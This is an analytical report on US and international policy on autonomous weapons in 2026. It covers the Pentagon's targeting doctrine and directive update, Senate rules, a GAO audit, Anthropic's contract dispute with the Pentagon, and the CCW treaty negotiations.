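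Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said one aim of the 2023 update was to create a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). The arguments of 2026 suggest that the update only partly achieved this aim.

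### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures the US armed forces use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not announce the change, but Bloomberg reported it in June, in an article that NDTV republished.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It outlines a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

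A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The reply is compatible with the doctrine, because the reply describes the present and the new chapter describes a possible future. But it is a weaker assurance than it seems. The official did not define "critical", and because the Pentagon's directive does not require the practice, the Pentagon can abandon it without breaking any rule. The part about targets covers only AI technologies, so it need not apply to older weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can select and fire at targets without AI.

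The doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The new edition has more on reducing civilian harm, although Bloomberg could not establish whether this was a response to the strike on the school in Minab. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much weight the warnings carry, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

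### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum contains few instructions about weapons. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

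The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. A drone with no radio link would probably not meet a strict reading of this definition, since nobody can monitor or correct it during an attack. Under a looser reading, it would be enough for the military to correct the software between missions.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version remained the latest public statement of the policy. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it, since it had revised its targeting doctrine that spring without telling the public.

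A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Patriot accidents of 2003 support his concern, because they killed three British and American airmen.

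In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz are less worried about the order itself. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, writes that an update was already expected and makes sense given how fast the technology is changing. He sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, which keeps humans responsible for what AI systems do. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out, because accountability works only if those in charge respect the checks on their power.

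### The Senate committee's rules

A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and give it more content. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems it covers would have to:

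- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end their operation
- have a fail-safe that permits manual control
- give controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

Taken literally, this would require at least a human on the loop, which the directive does not require. A munition that searches an area without a radio link could hardly comply. A timer might count as a way to end the munition's operation, but not as supervision. The rule on records would help investigators after a mistaken attack, but a munition that destroys itself would have to transmit its records first, and an enemy could jam the transmission.

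The draft would also make the Pentagon's senior review a legal requirement and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that the systems work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also ban the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

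The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and did not intend to discourage autonomous weapons. Most of the text came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Support from both parties makes the rules more likely to survive than if only one had backed them. But the committee's draft is not law, and both houses of Congress have to agree on the final bill.

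### How well the Pentagon follows its own guidance

On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how Pentagon teams apply the department's AI guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the results. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different project. Some projects identify battlefield targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

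Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after the military deployed it. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since careful testing usually finds some risks.

The sample covered only ten of more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage. The tenets, from a 2021 memo, are not binding. The staffing shortage is more troubling. The division that helps teach staff about the guidance was allowed to hire ten people, but in February it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify the oversight office's duties, but had not acted on them by 22 October.

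The Pentagon is expanding its use of uncrewed weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027, although Congress must authorise a new command of this kind.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, supplied software to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used it in operations against Iran. But the company refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

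The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Its policy required every supplier of AI models to accept any lawful use, and it asked Anthropic to remove the two limits from its contract. The government held that the law, as the government applies it, should determine what the military may do with software it has bought, and that a private company should not be able to add its own restrictions.

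When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a possible source of sabotage, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI, its main rival, made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation unlawful retaliation. That month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order. In August she ruled that the government had acted illegally. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that she found officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. She also noted that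 the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a danger.

Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic is contesting another designation, made under a different law, in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 22 October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have meant the designation that Lin's ruling did not cover.

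Governments and companies both have reasonable arguments about control. Governments can argue that voters can remove them but not a company's managers, and that commanders would find it hard to plan if every supplier set different limits. A supplier that could switch off software during an operation would also be a serious danger. In June the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company could do this, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, as far as the law permits.

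But refusing in advance to sell a product for a certain use is different from disabling it later, because the military knows about a limit in a contract and can buy from someone else. The supplier may also know more than the military about where the product fails. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is also a reason to doubt that the Pentagon could tell whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets.

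If a human is always in the loop, as the Pentagon says, the limit on weapons would hardly have restricted it in 2026. The Pentagon was presumably defending its freedom to use AI differently later, and the principle that suppliers do not set military policy. The limit would not have affected most weapons that already select targets, such as the Phalanx and the Harpy, because they do not need a model like Claude. It would matter more for software that plans and directs attacks by many weapons.

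Lin's ruling concerned the punishment of a critic and did not make Anthropic's limits binding on the military. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss who should decide what the military may do with AI. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, considers the company, the president's own reading of the law, the courts and Congress, and argues that Congress should decide. That seems the best answer, since Congress can set limits that apply to every supplier and that voters can change.

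### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could control or use lawfully, and to regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, where they operate and for how long. Campaigners and the ICRC want the ban to include weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording that would ban any lethal autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

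States have discussed such rules for years in the CCW. At its review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules but could not get agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support.

In 2023 the CCW's members gave a group of experts a narrower task, to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's draft. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block negotiations.

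### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair and the delegations described the report at a meeting the following week, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them and calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully. It also includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

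Italy told the meeting that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". The report therefore does not require a human in the loop, and a state could argue that choosing an area and a time limit before launch is enough. Turkey said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

The description of the weapons also excludes a category that resembles the American semi-autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of target and it determines which objects belong to that class, the description covers the weapon.

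Several delegations regretted what the final negotiations had removed.

| What earlier drafts contained | Who regretted its loss |
|---|---|
| Requirements that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable | Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Cuba |
| A ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit | Brazil, the ICRC |
| A new legal review after someone modifies a weapon | Ireland |
| Human authorisation for significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets | Norway |
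| References to ethics | Ireland, Panama, Cuba |

The cuts matter because they removed the most specific parts. The ICRC had urged states to keep several of them. It told the meeting that the report restated general principles without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use the weapons.

It is not certain who made the cuts. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought many changes at the last minute. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike. The United States told the September meeting that the group had lacked the time to agree on some subjects, including when states should review a modified weapon. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different parts of the text.

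The report creates no new law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and the ICRC still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The vote in October and the conference in November

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to A News, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 of the UN's 193 members to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, but they do not bind states, and supporting an "instrument" is easier than supporting a treaty. When the CCW's members met a month later, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

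That meeting, the CCW's seventh review conference, opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November after all-night negotiations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States reportedly suggested five years. The conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

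This is a modest step forward because the experts now have to draft an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. But they still have to settle the main dispute, and any state that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 will be able to block one in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said that postponing a treaty put civilians at risk.

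### Who opposed a binding mandate

Press accounts of the conference agree that Russia opposed a mandate for a treaty, but they differ on the positions of other countries. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes Russia as the leader of the opposition. Diplomats said Russian delegates deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans sought a statement everyone could accept. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding commitments.

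The UN's September transcript helps to test these reports, because it records what governments said about their own positions.

| Government | Position in September | Reported position in November |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and each state should choose its own methods of control | Led the opposition to a treaty mandate |
| United States | The experts need several more years to clarify how existing law applies | Sought consensus, but not a binding commitment |
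| Israel | Talks should continue in the CCW, and the experts' report does not prejudge their outcome | Opposed binding commitments, according to The News International |
| France | A mandate to negotiate would be acceptable, but so might another that everyone supports | Opposed a new binding law in one account, proposed a mix of binding and non-binding rules in another |
| China | The next mandate must be acceptable to all | Supported a new protocol or was ready to |

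The case against Russia is the strongest. In September its delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and considered autonomous weapons helpful in complying with the law of war. In November it also used procedure to slow the talks. According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia objected on the first day to observers being present, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates into informal meetings.

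In September the United States asked for more annual sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, but did not reject a treaty outright. More time could produce better rules, since the experts ran into technical disagreements. It would also let the United States develop its weapons without new legal limits in the meantime. American delegates may have been more cooperative than the Russians, but neither country wanted to commit to a binding result.

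There is less evidence about Israel. In its cautious September statement, Israel did not explicitly object to a treaty, but it stressed that the experts' report left the nature of any agreement open.

According to Antena 3's summary, the Guardian also listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. This is consistent with Turkey's statement in September that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument. France said it would accept a mandate to negotiate, which is harder to reconcile with the list unless France meant an instrument with only some binding parts. In the same account, European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were ready to, so the account probably simplifies some positions.

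### Whether to negotiate outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, without the countries that object. States adopted the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. Stop Killer Robots has identified the UN General Assembly as another possible forum. A majority there could start negotiations despite Russia's objection.

The main argument against leaving the CCW is that the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without them. India, South Korea and South Africa also warned against moving the talks or creating parallel rules, although South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all take part in the CCW.

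That advantage matters less if they never agree to anything. The CCW has not adopted a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to The Guardian, although its members agreed to binding rules in 2003 on explosives left behind after wars. A treaty without the major powers would not bind them, but it could stop other countries from buying or making the banned weapons. It could also provide definitions and limits that the major powers might adopt later. The case for leaving will be much stronger if the experts reach 2028 without agreeing on a legal form.
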